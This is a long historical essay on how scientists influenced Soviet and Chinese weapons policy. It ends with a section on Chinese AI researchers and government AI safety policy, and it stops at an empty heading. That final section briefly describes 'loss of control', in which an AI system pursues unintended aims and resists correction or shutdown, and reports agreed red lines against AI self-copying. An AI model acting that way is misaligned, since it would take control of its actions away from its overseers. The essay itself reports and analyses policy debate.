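In the spring of 1989 the Soviet Union held its first contested elections in seventy years. Sakharov won a seat in the new parliament and used it to criticize the government on television until he died that December. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Spencer's notes of a conversation with Evangelista, dates a decline in civilian advisers' influence on Gorbachev to about the same time, when the party began to lose its monopoly and he faced pressure from many other people. Shevardnadze described the government's side of the problem, saying that directives work only among people who share the center's interests or fear it.

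Supporters of nuclear testing were as free to argue in public as its opponents. Military officers in the parliament argued for continuing the tests unless the United States stopped too. Marshal Akhromeyev made this case on Moscow television in October 1990. When the last Soviet test took place on Novaya Zemlya later that month, the leaders of the surrounding Arkhangelsk region protested.

But the tests did stop, as the scientists had wanted, which complicates the claim that scientists lost their effect. The main credit belongs to the protest movement in Kazakhstan. Velikhov joked to Cochran about flying 100,000 Kazakhs to Washington on Aeroflot, with or without visas, to demonstrate at the White House. Scientists had less influence on the decision than they would have had a few years earlier, when Velikhov had needed only to persuade Gorbachev. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who could fill a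 stadium, could now do more against testing than any physicist.

The case of missile defense supports Evangelista's explanation better. Russian designers of missile defenses could now look for American partners, as Velikhov had. In November 1990 Keith Payne, an American supporter of such systems, cited a Soviet military journal as evidence that Moscow was coming to accept them. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin proposed that the two countries build a global defense together. Velikhov and his colleagues opposed such systems, but their access to the old leadership no longer helped them.

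Meanwhile the Americans in the partnership had more influence at home. *The paradox of state strength* gives Cochran, von Hippel and Christopher Paine of NRDC much of the credit for President Clinton's decision not to resume testing. Their success shows that a decentralized government can also listen to scientists, especially when an election has just replaced its leaders.

### Four patterns of relations with the state

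Evangelista studied how particular ideas reached policymakers. In *Between Markets and the State* (1993), Solingen, another political scientist, asked what kind of bargain whole scientific communities make with their governments. She distinguished four patterns by how much freedom scientists have and how far the state restricts their dealings with foreigners.

| Pattern | Relations between scientists and the state | Main examples |
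|---|---|---|
| Happy convergence | They agree on most things. Scientists choose their research, live comfortably and rarely act as a political force | Pluralist countries, especially those with little external conflict |
| Passive resistance | Scientists are moderately unhappy with controls or with limits on foreign contacts, but mostly keep quiet | Milder periods of Soviet history, reform periods in China, Nazi Germany |
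| Ritual confrontation | Scientists complain regularly, and officials expect this and resent them | Brazil and Argentina in the 1970s |
| Deadly encounters | The state destroys scientists or whole disciplines through camps or exile | Stalin's Soviet Union, China's Cultural Revolution |

Sakharov fits three of Solingen's patterns in turn, although Solingen did not sort individuals this way. His life in the early 1950s resembled happy convergence, as he had money, honors and work he loved. His private objections from 1958 to 1967 resemble passive resistance, though he was more persistent than the term suggests. After 1968 he and the authorities settled into open letters, press campaigns and hunger strikes, which is close to ritual confrontation, although force-feeding him went beyond ritual. Sakharov escaped deadly confrontation, whereas the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, brother of the Academy's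 president Sergei Vavilov, died in prison in 1943.

Velikhov fits Solingen's category of happy convergence for almost his whole career, although her scheme would predict passive resistance in the Soviet Union. He and Sakharov were both physicists and academicians who had done weapons work, and they lived under the same government. A theory about political and economic systems cannot explain why one of them broke with the state and the other did not. Solingen accepts this limit and treats the role of individuals as secondary.

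Her account better explains what the state could do to each of them. Governments control scientists by rewarding them, by persuading them and by using their authority, including physical force. Salaries in the Soviet military sector were two or three times those in industrial institutes. With no private employers, a physicist who lost favor could not take his skills to another company. When Sakharov stopped keeping his side of the bargain, the state first withdrew the rewards and later used force.

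Solingen also describes a tactic she calls "cognitive subversion", in which scientists under authoritarian rule criticize a policy's technical faults to raise a deeper political objection. Brazilian physicists did this with their country's nuclear program in the 1970s. Velikhov's studies of SDI worked similarly. He showed publicly that an American system would fail, which the censors readily allowed, and the same calculations were also evidence against the Soviet systems he could not mention.

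### The economic explanation

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, also political scientists, think all such accounts overstate the influence of ideas. They argue that the Soviet Union retreated from the Cold War mainly because it could no longer afford it. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), they date the turning point to the mid-1970s, when a long economic slowdown became much worse. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one, even by CIA estimates that probably overstated Soviet performance.

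A growth gap of one point a year leaves the slower economy about a tenth smaller relative to its rival after ten years. Before the First World War, Britain lagged Germany by 0.8 points a year, and British politicians despaired over it. The Soviet Union also started from a much weaker position. By the same generous estimates, its economy had never exceeded 57 percent of the American one. At that size, it had to spend about 1.75 times the American share of national income to match the American military budget. In the early 1980s it was spending 15 to 20 percent of its national income on defense, at least four times the American share.

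The Soviet Union was also falling behind in the technology that new weapons needed. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made almost 8.7 million. A week before the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the country would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge that reformers had new ideas, but argue that these were largely a product of the country's economic decline, and that skeptical officials accepted them because the decline was undeniable. Their best evidence comes from conservatives, who disliked Western thinking. Many of them fought particular concessions, such as giving up the Oka missile, but agreed that the country had to cut its military burden, and they never offered a general alternative.

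In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002), Robert English, a historian of the Soviet reformers, faulted Brooks and Wohlforth for neglecting the influence of Gorbachev and the "new thinkers" around him. He thought that most of the old leadership had been "largely content to muddle through indefinitely", so decline alone would not have produced reform. He also pointed out that hard-liners had obstructed arms control. In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (2002), Brooks and Wohlforth answered that they had never called retreat inevitable, only the most likely response. They also noted that English thought economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument with conservatives. By then the two sides were arguing about how probable the other outcomes had been, which neither could quantify.

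The economic explanation does not cover the earlier Soviet cases, and Brooks and Wohlforth did not intend it to. Khrushchev signed the test ban in 1963 and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, before the sharp economic decline began. The explanation also fits the timing of events in the 1980s poorly. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves say that Gorbachev at first planned to raise military spending, and that his foreign policy became radical only in 1988, as the budget deficit rose from 2.4 percent of national income in 1986 to 8.8 percent. He had stopped nuclear tests in 1985, let in the seismologists in 1986, and separated the issue of missiles in Europe from SDI in 1987. These decisions, in which scientists were most involved, came before the worst of the economic crisis.

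Economic pressure was also a poor guide to which weapons the country could do without. It gave Gorbachev a reason to avoid an expensive race, but the physicists had to supply the arguments about whether an American shield would work and how cheaply he could defeat it. If the shield had been likely to work, even a poor country might have had to answer it at almost any price. Sakharov, Turchin and Medvedev had also warned in 1970 about the lag in computers, well before the leaders began to worry about it. They evidently saw the problem without the prompting of an economic crisis, but no one in power would listen until the crisis came.

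The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Evangelista agrees that shortages weakened resistance to reform. His 2023 lecture, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists the cost of the arms race among the reasons for Soviet restraint, along with memories of the Second World War and respect for scientists. The historian Suri, in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, also emphasizes both the leaders and economic and social change. The economy probably explains why Gorbachev was looking for a way out, and men like Velikhov help explain why he thought the one he chose was safe.

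### Ovchinnikov and biological weapons

Evangelista's mechanism does not require the persuasive scientist to favor disarmament. In the early 1970s the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and several colleagues told military and party leaders that the new techniques for altering genes could produce new kinds of biological weapon, and that the West was ahead in the field. Ovchinnikov had entered the Academy in his thirties, and he became a vice president in 1974, four years before Velikhov.

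Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* describes how the Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in April 1972 and, within about two years, set up a secret program to develop them. Much of the program was run under a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Its scientists' work included trying to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. The program employed tens of thousands of people and continued under Gorbachev. Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

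Other biologists could sympathize with Ovchinnikov's motive. Lysenko had wrecked Soviet genetics, and the military could pay for laboratories, foreign equipment and journals that the Academy could not afford, so Ovchinnikov revived the science by offering the state a weapon. He used the same advantages that Velikhov later used against SDI: high rank, modern expertise and leaders who could not check what he told them. Secrecy also helped him. Commissions of independent scientists had examined beam weapons and Chelomei's interceptors, but none examined Ovchinnikov's proposal because only a small circle knew of it.

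In September 1972 Millionshchikov, the senior Soviet figure in Pugwash, drafted a report to the Academy's presidium on the movement's first 15 years. Evangelista found it in the Academy's archive. It credits Pugwash proposals with leading to six agreements, including the ban on biological weapons. At about the same time, another part of the Academy was helping the state prepare to break that ban.

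### The scientists who did not object

Most weapons scientists neither proposed a disarmament treaty nor protested against a test. Khariton ran weapons design for 46 years and never publicly opposed the government's nuclear policy. He could be stubborn in private, as he was over laser weapons, but he argued only about whether a weapon would work.

Fear was only part of the reason so few weapons scientists protested publicly. Many designers believed that their bombs had prevented a war, and they could point out that none had come. They were also well paid and rarely knew enough about policy to challenge it. Solingen found that scientists in many countries have usually cooperated with the state, even when it destroyed their colleagues. Sakharov traced his concern with war and peace to the circle of scientists and engineers around him, so there must have been more private doubt than public protest,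 though nobody knows how much doubt there was.

### Memoirs, tributes and thin archives

Historians write about Sakharov and Velikhov because both men became famous, and Velikhov became famous partly because his advice prevailed. Other scientists may have given equally good advice to a minister who discarded it. If so, the known cases make influence look more common than it was.

Most of the evidence about private conversations also comes from people who took part in them. Evangelista interviewed Velikhov, Sagdeev, Stone and others on the same side. He also worked in Soviet archives, but told Spencer that they held less than one might hope. The fullest short account of Velikhov's career is the 2025 tribute by von Hippel and colleagues, who were all his friends or partners. They call his achievements in reducing the nuclear danger unparalleled. In 2025 some of them also exchanged memories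 of him in Peace Magazine, where Garwin mentioned tape recordings that he hoped still existed. These old friends have told one another the same stories for 30 years, so their accounts are not really independent.

Official documents are biased too. Millionshchikov was telling the presidium that its money had been well spent, so he had good reason to describe Pugwash favorably. The accounts of Ovchinnikov's role in the weapons program also come mostly from participants, who may have preferred to blame him because he had died in 1988.

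Stronger evidence comes from two opponents, who had no wish to flatter the scientists. Akhromeyev and Georgy Kornienko, a former deputy foreign minister, wrote in their memoir that Shevardnadze was ready as early as December 1987 to separate strategic missile cuts from SDI, and that the two of them had resisted. Their account confirms that Sakharov's wider proposal had a supporter in the government well before the policy changed in 1989, but it does not show where Shevardnadze got the idea. Jeremy Stone had argued for the same separation in Moscow as early as April 1985.

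### Velikhov under Yeltsin and Putin

Velikhov outlasted the government he had served. According to von Hippel and colleagues, he persuaded Yeltsin to sign an order that kept the Kurchatov Institute from being privatized, and he helped turn the Soviet Academy back into a Russian one. In 1991 he and his wife started a program to teach schoolchildren about markets and running a business. He estimated that it was reaching nearly a million pupils a year two decades later.

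Under Vladimir Putin, Velikhov became the first head of the Civic Chamber, an advisory body set up in 2006 to carry citizens' concerns to officials. Critics saw it as a substitute for the independent organizations and parliament that Putin was weakening, and Velikhov's name made it more respectable. Velikhov understood this. In his 2012 memoir he called the Russia of the time "a hellish mixture of wild capitalism and the remnants of serfdom", and told a joke in which a lawyer assures a man that he has a right to do something, but says no when the man asks whether he can do it.

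In 1990, as hard-liners gathered against Gorbachev, he explained his approach to one of his American friends by saying, "You should not fall dead before you are shot." This is good advice for keeping an institute running, but it also gives a person a reason to stay on under almost any government. Sakharov would not have accepted it after 1968.

Putin's Russia offers a rough test of Evangelista's theory. He noted that if a loose system became centralized again, people with access to the leader should become more effective, as long as the leader had some reason to want their ideas. Putin centralized power, and Velikhov had rank and access, but his friends' account of these years includes no weapons decision that he changed. Unlike Gorbachev, who had wanted arguments against the arms race, Putin wanted missiles that could get past American defenses.

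### Russian scientists since 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine, the science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* published an open letter against the war by Russian scientists and science journalists. They wrote that Russia alone was responsible, and that isolation would prevent them from doing their work properly. Several thousand people signed. No comparable letter in Sakharov's time had so many signatures, and in 1970 he could not find a single major scientist to sign his appeal. Within two weeks parliament made spreading "false information" about the army a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The government soon labeled the newspaper a foreign agent.

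The letter had no visible effect on the war. More than 180 university rectors signed a statement supporting Putin. On 14 April Ukrainian missiles sank the cruiser *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea fleet. Velikhov's American guests had measured a nuclear warhead aboard the same ship in 1989, when it was called *Slava*.

The Academy was in no position to lead a protest. A 2013 reform had taken away its control of its research institutes. In September 2022 its president, the physicist Alexander Sergeev, withdrew on the eve of an election for a second term, saying he had been forced to, so members never voted on his candidacy. They had not voted on expelling Sakharov in 1980 either, because the party leadership did not risk a secret ballot.

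Loyal work on weapons has not protected scientists either. Since the summer of 2022 the security service has arrested three senior specialists in hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound) from one institute in Novosibirsk: Anatoly Maslov, Valery Zvegintsev and the institute's director, Alexander Shiplyuk. Putin had presented hypersonic missiles as a national triumph in 2018. After closed trials, courts convicted Maslov and Shiplyuk of treason in 2024 and sentenced them to 14 and 15 years.

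Because the trials were secret, outsiders cannot check the evidence. In May 2023, colleagues at the institute published an open letter defending the men. They wrote that the institute's experts had repeatedly examined the men's articles and conference papers and found nothing secret. They said any article or talk could now lead to a treason charge, and that they did not understand how to go on doing their jobs.

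Solingen expected relations between scientists and states to become more alike around the world as countries opened their economies and politics. She also expected scientists to emigrate more for better pay than to escape repression, but warned that it was too early to be sure of either prediction. Evangelista asked in 2023 whether anyone could revive the old coalition of Russian, American and European scientists. The last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons expired in February 2026. Velikhov had built his influence on visits to Princeton and friendships with American physicists, and a Russian weapons specialist with a similar record would now have to worry about being prosecuted for it.

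## 1985 to 1999: Chinese nuclear weapons scientists and arms control

Soviet engineers helped China build its first nuclear weapons center as a replica of Arzamas-16, according to the Nuclear Museum, and in June 1958 a Soviet delegation went to Beijing to explain how a bomb works. The help ended when the two governments quarreled. China exploded an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Some of the physicists who built these weapons later became China's first experts on arms control, and from 1988 they met with CISAC, the American committee that already held regular talks with Soviet scientists. Their role was partly similar to Velikhov's in the Soviet Union, although their best-documented advice to China's leaders was to conduct more nuclear tests.

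*Controlled Exchanges*, by the historian Zuoyue Wang (2019), is the fullest account of the Chinese nuclear weapons scientists and draws on American diaries and meeting records as well as Chinese memoirs. Its central Chinese figure is Zhu Guangya, the chief organizer of China's bomb project. In 1946 the Nationalist government sent Zhu, T. D. Lee and a few other students to the United States to learn how to make atomic bombs. American secrecy made that impossible, so Zhu took a doctorate in nuclear physics and went home in 1950. Lee stayed in America and won a Nobel Prize.

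### The advice to test faster

Zhu first worked on arms control in 1963, when the premier, Zhou Enlai, asked him to assess the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In his report, "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam", Zhu argued that the Americans and Soviets had already done almost all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground. China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon, so he thought the treaty was mainly meant to stop it from getting the bomb. This was unfair to people like Sakharov, who cared about fallout, but Kennedy did hope that the treaty would hold China back. Zhu advised his government to master underground testing quickly.

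In 1986 Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, gave up atmospheric tests under foreign pressure, overruling the men who ran the weapons program. They learned from this that international politics could suddenly change their work, and they worried that Gorbachev's moratorium might lead to a ban on all tests. China had carried out only 32 tests, the last in December 1984, and its designers had not finished the small warheads they wanted for new missiles.

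Deng Jiaxian, a former head of the weapons laboratories, was dying of cancer that year. He called two colleagues to his hospital bed: Yu Min, who had designed the hydrogen bomb, and Hu Side. *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray 2015) describes how they wrote a report for the Chinese party's Central Committee. They predicted that the other nuclear powers would soon no longer need tests and might then agree to ban them, so they argued that China should test faster and finish its warheads first. They used personal contacts to get the report directly to Deng Xiaoping, and the Central Committee approved it and provided the money.

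Their forecast was right and about ten years early. China resumed testing in June 1987. The Soviet moratorium, which Velikhov was trying to prolong, thus helped speed up another country's tests. The Chinese designers had good reason to reject Sakharov's 1958 idea of deploying reworked devices untested, since they had far fewer test results than the Americans, who eventually conducted more than 1,000 tests.

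Evangelista's theory that a centralized state acts quickly once its leader agrees fits this case well. It also fits the response to a letter that Wang Ganchang, who had led the bomb's experimental work, and three other scientists sent to Deng Xiaoping on 3 March 1986. They urged China to keep up with foreign advances in high technology. Liu (2019), in *863计划* (the 863 Program), lists SDI among the foreign programs that worried them and reports that Deng approved the proposal within two days. Velikhov had advised Gorbachev not to match SDI, whereas these scientists treated SDI as one more reason to catch up. However, they asked for a broad research program rather than a missile defense system.

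The closest Chinese parallel to Velikhov's advice concerned the neutron bomb, a small hydrogen bomb that kills mostly by radiation and causes less blast damage. The Americans had designed it to stop Soviet tanks without destroying European cities. In 1988 Liu Huaqiu, a defense analyst who had been involved in testing the Chinese version, argued in print that China did not need it. He reasoned that China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first, that its border with the Soviet Union was nearly empty, and that accurate conventional weapons would be a better use of the money.

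China tested a neutron bomb that September but apparently never deployed it. Liu may deserve some credit for that, but the general who had championed the weapon had retired in 1985, and a Soviet invasion now seemed much less likely. Liu wanted China to master the technology and keep it in reserve.

### Panofsky in Beijing

Wolfgang Panofsky, who chaired CISAC, had directed Stanford's particle accelerator laboratory and was advising the Chinese government on its first large collider. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), he was invited to join Deng Xiaoping at the groundbreaking. But when he proposed talks on arms control, the Chinese Academy of Sciences replied that it was a civilian body and therefore the wrong partner.

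On 23 May 1988 he finally met about 30 Chinese scientists and analysts at the institute that was building the collider. He had only an American student with him, to take notes. In his diary he had called the guest list "somewhat frightening", because it included people who worked directly on nuclear weapons. Yu Min and Hu Side, who had helped write the 1986 report, were there.

The Chinese asked how CISAC worked, who paid for it and whether the government took its advice. Panofsky answered that private foundations paid and that he could not be certain whether the government took the advice. One participant pointed out that China had no such organization. Another said that if the government paid for the talks, the Chinese would not be speaking as independent scientists.

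Zhu stayed away, but Lee, a former fellow student, arranged for him to have lunch with Panofsky the next day. Zhu mentioned "political sensitivity" and promised to do his best. Lee also vouched for Panofsky in a letter to Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who still had influence over nuclear policy.

In October a CISAC delegation spent two days in Beijing with six Chinese specialists. They discussed weapons in space, limits on testing, deep cuts in the superpowers' arsenals and the effect of nuclear weapons on stability in Asia. Michael May, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, found the Chinese proposals fairly idealistic. The proposals also left most of the work to the superpowers.

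Hu Side argued on technical grounds against treaties that ban only tests above a certain yield. He said the main problem for designers was the primary, the fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb, and that it usually yielded less than 10 kilotons. A 10-kiloton limit would therefore let them keep testing the hardest part, and even a 1-kiloton limit would allow useful experiments. He thought the United States and the Soviet Union should instead cut their tests to one to three a year. His physics was sound, and the proposal would also not have required China to test less, since it tested about once a year.

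Hu was speaking for others as well as himself. Zhu had needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, the party body that controls the armed forces, to open the talks. Hu recalled in 2012 that the Chinese participants reported to Zhu every night, and that Zhu suggested questions to ask and opinions to express. At the closing banquet, Panofsky gave Zhu a brief report on the meeting, but noted in his diary that Zhu did not seem interested in the details.

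### The Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control

The army's attack on protesters in Beijing in June 1989 interrupted the exchange. In 1991 Zhu became chairman of a new Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, CISAC's permanent counterpart. Its core came from the October 1988 meeting:

| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Hu Side | Warhead design institute; head of all the weapons laboratories from 1994 |
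| Du Xiangwan | Hu's deputy at the design institute; later a leader of the group |
| He Zuoxiu | Theoretical physicist who had worked on the bombs |
| Huang Zuwei | Missile specialist |
| Liu Huaqiu | Defense analyst and critic of the neutron bomb |
| Zou Yunhua | Zhu's assistant on arms control |

The government commission in charge of defense science first sponsored the group, and a nominally private peace association later took over. All the members were government employees, as were those of Velikhov's Committee of Soviet Scientists. Velikhov's committee had published its studies of SDI, but the Chinese group met CISAC without publicity or open reports.

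In October 1991 Zhu led the group to Irvine, California, on his first visit to the United States in 41 years. There he said that the military significance of nuclear weapons "has been exaggerated", and that nuclear powers should keep them only to deter others from using theirs. Wang calls this remarkable for a man who had spent his career making them. But since its first test China had promised not to be the first to use nuclear weapons, so Zhu could say this without departing from official policy.

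A paper that Zhu coauthored in 1992 is better evidence that he had come to think like his American counterparts. He argued that scientists should evaluate new weapons fully, because countermeasures might make a weapon hardly worth developing. Velikhov had said much the same about SDI. But that year, as Washington moved toward a test ban, Zhu and his colleagues persuaded their government to speed up testing for a second time.

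### "Only a few" more tests

In June 1993 Thomas Cochran, Richard Garwin and four other Americans went to Beijing to discuss the test ban with about 25 Chinese experts. The Natural Resources Defense Council's record of the meeting, *The Comprehensive Test Ban*, shows the Chinese repeating their government's positions. Hu said that the superpowers should first stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and reduce their stocks, although Panofsky had heard in private in 1988 that China was softening these conditions. Chen Xueyin, a senior weapons scientist, quoted CISAC itself to argue that the United States could not gain security by making other countries less secure.

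The Chinese were franker about their own program. They said they were developing explosives that would not go off in an accident and that this required more tests, "not very many, only a few". They were unsure whether they could finish by 1996. By the usual count, China had then tested 38 times and went on to test seven more times, for a total of 45. The number of further tests was eight if Zhang, in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, is right that two devices exploded at the same time in June 1996.

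The following year Du told the director of Los Alamos, Siegfried Hecker, that China would certainly sign a treaty, but only after a few more tests. In October 1994 Hu hosted Hecker at China's main weapons laboratory. Hecker learned only later that China had tested a bomb that week, as he recalls in Hecker (2026), *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Chinese officials defended the test as a way to catch up with the other nuclear powers and promised to stop testing by 1996.

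China carried out its last announced test on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium within hours. In this test, the designers demonstrated the safer explosives they had been working on in 1993. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 24 September. It has not ratified the treaty, and in February 2026 an American official accused it of a secret test in June 2020, according to Alam and Singh (2026).

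### Whether the Americans changed Chinese policy

Some of the American participants believed that the CISAC talks had influenced Chinese policy. Garwin listed China's signature of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty among the talks' achievements. Panofsky thought the talks had probably helped persuade China to give up its claim to "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers had proposed for large excavations and similar work. He Zuoxiu, who had argued with Panofsky about these explosions, did change his mind, but he said the reason was pollution and not anything Panofsky said. Chinese archives are mostly closed, and nobody has produced a document that connects the talks with either decision.

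The contacts' role in training people is easier to show. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Arms Control in China Today* credits American foundations with paying for a small group of specialists from the Chinese weapons laboratories to study arms control in the 1990s. They later rose through the bureaucracy. Sun Xiangli, a graduate student at the 1993 meeting, spent time at Stanford and became director of arms control research at the laboratories' center for strategic studies.

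The Americans also explained how to manage without tests. At the 1993 meeting Garwin suggested that a country could train new designers under a ban by having them calculate the results of old tests and check their answers against the records. He said a country could keep its weapons reliable for decades or even centuries. By October 1994 the Chinese were telling Hecker they were planning for a future without tests in much the same way as the Americans. This may have made the ban easier for them to accept.

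But the scientists' superiors seem to have made the decision to sign. In 1993 two of the Chinese scientists said that China could stop testing by September 1996 if all the nuclear powers renounced at least the first use of nuclear weapons. The United States never did, and China signed anyway, so someone with more authority must have dropped the condition. The scientists had more influence on the timing. Because the leaders had taken their advice in 1986 and 1992, the designers had most of what they wanted by the time the treaty was ready, and little reason to oppose it. In 1993 the American laboratories had likewise given up tests in return for research money.

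### The Cox Report

Hecker's visits led to a program in which American and Chinese laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material. In June 1998 they spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials equipment for guarding it. By then the US government was investigating Chinese espionage. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA evidence that China had secret information about seven American warheads, including details of the W88, a modern submarine warhead. In 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen the designs of the most advanced American warheads.

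Suspicion fell on Los Alamos, where the government fired and then jailed a Chinese American scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage. It thought China had more likely used them to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it advised against cutting off scientific contacts.

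Such contacts give both countries chances to spy. Three of the five Americans who toured the Chinese test site in 1990 were associated with intelligence work. Hecker writes that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, but he is not a neutral judge, since he used to direct the laboratory.

The laboratories' joint program ended in 1999. The CISAC meetings continued, because CISAC was not part of the American government. In 2004 Hu told Hecker that he wanted to work with the American laboratories again, but General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of developing and making China's nuclear weapons, first wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons program, got the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial".

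Hu explained why the general would not give way. Most Chinese people had known little about their country's bomb program until their newspapers reported the American accusations, and many believed that its famous pioneers had stolen their designs. Even friends and relatives seemed to believe it. The government held a gala and gave the scientists medals, but Hu said that the report had hurt him and Qian personally. When some cooperation on nuclear security resumed, it was mainly with China's civilian institutes, and the Chinese participants had instructions not to call it "lab-to-lab".

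## 2017 to December 2026: Chinese AI researchers and their government

China's leading AI researchers discuss the dangers of their field in public, unlike the Chinese weapons scientists who met American colleagues without publicity in 1988 and reported to Zhu Guangya every night. In July 2024 Andrew Yao, perhaps the country's most respected computer scientist, told a conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", he said (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025). Two years later Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" in his opening speech at the same conference, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). Scientists used such language before China's leaders did, but no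 outsider knows whether they persuaded Xi.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. Researchers worry most about frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. The danger would grow if a system could improve its own design, because each version might then build a better one more quickly, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion.

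### Routes to the leadership

In 2017, the Chinese government published a national plan for developing AI. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that senior academics have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, while company executives have less. Academics fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when writing rules.

A few scientists have lectured to the Politburo, including Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, who spoke about AI in 2018. Three years later he, Huang Tiejun and five colleagues published a paper on AI with humanlike general abilities. They wrote that after an intelligence explosion the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Because the lecture came before the paper, it is not evidence that the leaders had heard this warning. The paper's remedies were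 weak. The blogger logogram points out in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* that Gao and his coauthors proposed evolutionary algorithms as a way to give AI human values and then, a paragraph later, called this extremely difficult.

Two groups of legal scholars have drafted complete AI laws, a model law published in 2023 and a scholars' draft published in 2024, but the legislature has passed neither. In August 2026 a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

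### Xue, Yao, Zeng and Zhou

Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has had the most visible influence on official language. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. In September 2021 the committee issued ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and again in July 2026.

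Xi may have adopted the committee's words but not its reasons. Party leaders had wanted "controllable" AI for years, and Sheehan thinks they mainly meant that China, not foreigners, should control it. Something similar happened to another of Xue's ideas. He was the main author of a 2024 paper that called AI safety a global public good, which governments should pay for and share. A text from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) presents this idea as a challenge to Western dominance.

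Yao spent 30 years at American universities and won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, before returning to China in 2004. He teaches at Tsinghua, where graduates of his undergraduate program have founded leading AI companies. Xi praised his work in a public letter in 2024. In a 2023 paper, Yao and Xue joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. China has not required this of its companies. Yao has had more success in building institutions, including a series of dialogues with foreign scientists.

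Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, speaks most openly about extinction. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI might replace humankind and cause its extinction, a warning quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to restrain AI. He sits on the national AI governance committee and directs a Beijing institute that evaluates Chinese models. On 9 January 2026 *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, printed a conversation between Zeng and one of its commentators about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In February China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) argued that it was better "to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster. Editors of state newspapers evidently considered the subject acceptable, but this does not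 show that the government had decided to slow AI development.

Zhou Bowen directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. He worked at IBM in the United States for over a decade and later led AI at a Chinese online retailer. He argues that safety and capability should advance equally. His laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has called for spending as much on addressing risks as on development, but his academy produces little safety research.

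The laboratory also trains large models, which gives its staff practical knowledge that outside testers would lack, but its authority is limited. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found little public evidence that it can demand to see a company's model before release, or that its test results affect official approval. In testing other companies' models, it would also be judging its competitors. So the main result of Zhou's advice is the research in his own laboratory.

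### Talks with foreign scientists

Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Later sessions met in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Beijing session in March 2024, participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI developers should not cross. They agreed, among other things, that no AI system should copy itself without human approval or help people develop weapons of mass destruction.

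Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, was one of the Chinese signers. Two months later his company became the first in China to sign international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. In September 2024 an official Chinese safety framework listed self-copying AI among future dangers. The dialogue may have contributed to both steps, but the Seoul organizers wanted Chinese companies to sign anyway, and officials could have read about self-copying AI in many Western papers.

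Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, have run a separate dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by August 2026, according to CISS (2026). The two sides wrote a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of the same terms, so that each can understand how the other uses them.

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, explains why such contacts survived when official cooperation collapsed. Private foundations pay for the Brookings dialogue, and researchers can keep meeting without an agreement between their governments. Li also writes that the Chinese institutions are close to the state, which gives them influence at home but makes foreigners wonder whether their members speak for themselves. The Americans, according to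 Li, are more independent but have little contact with the experts who brief Congress on competition with China.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

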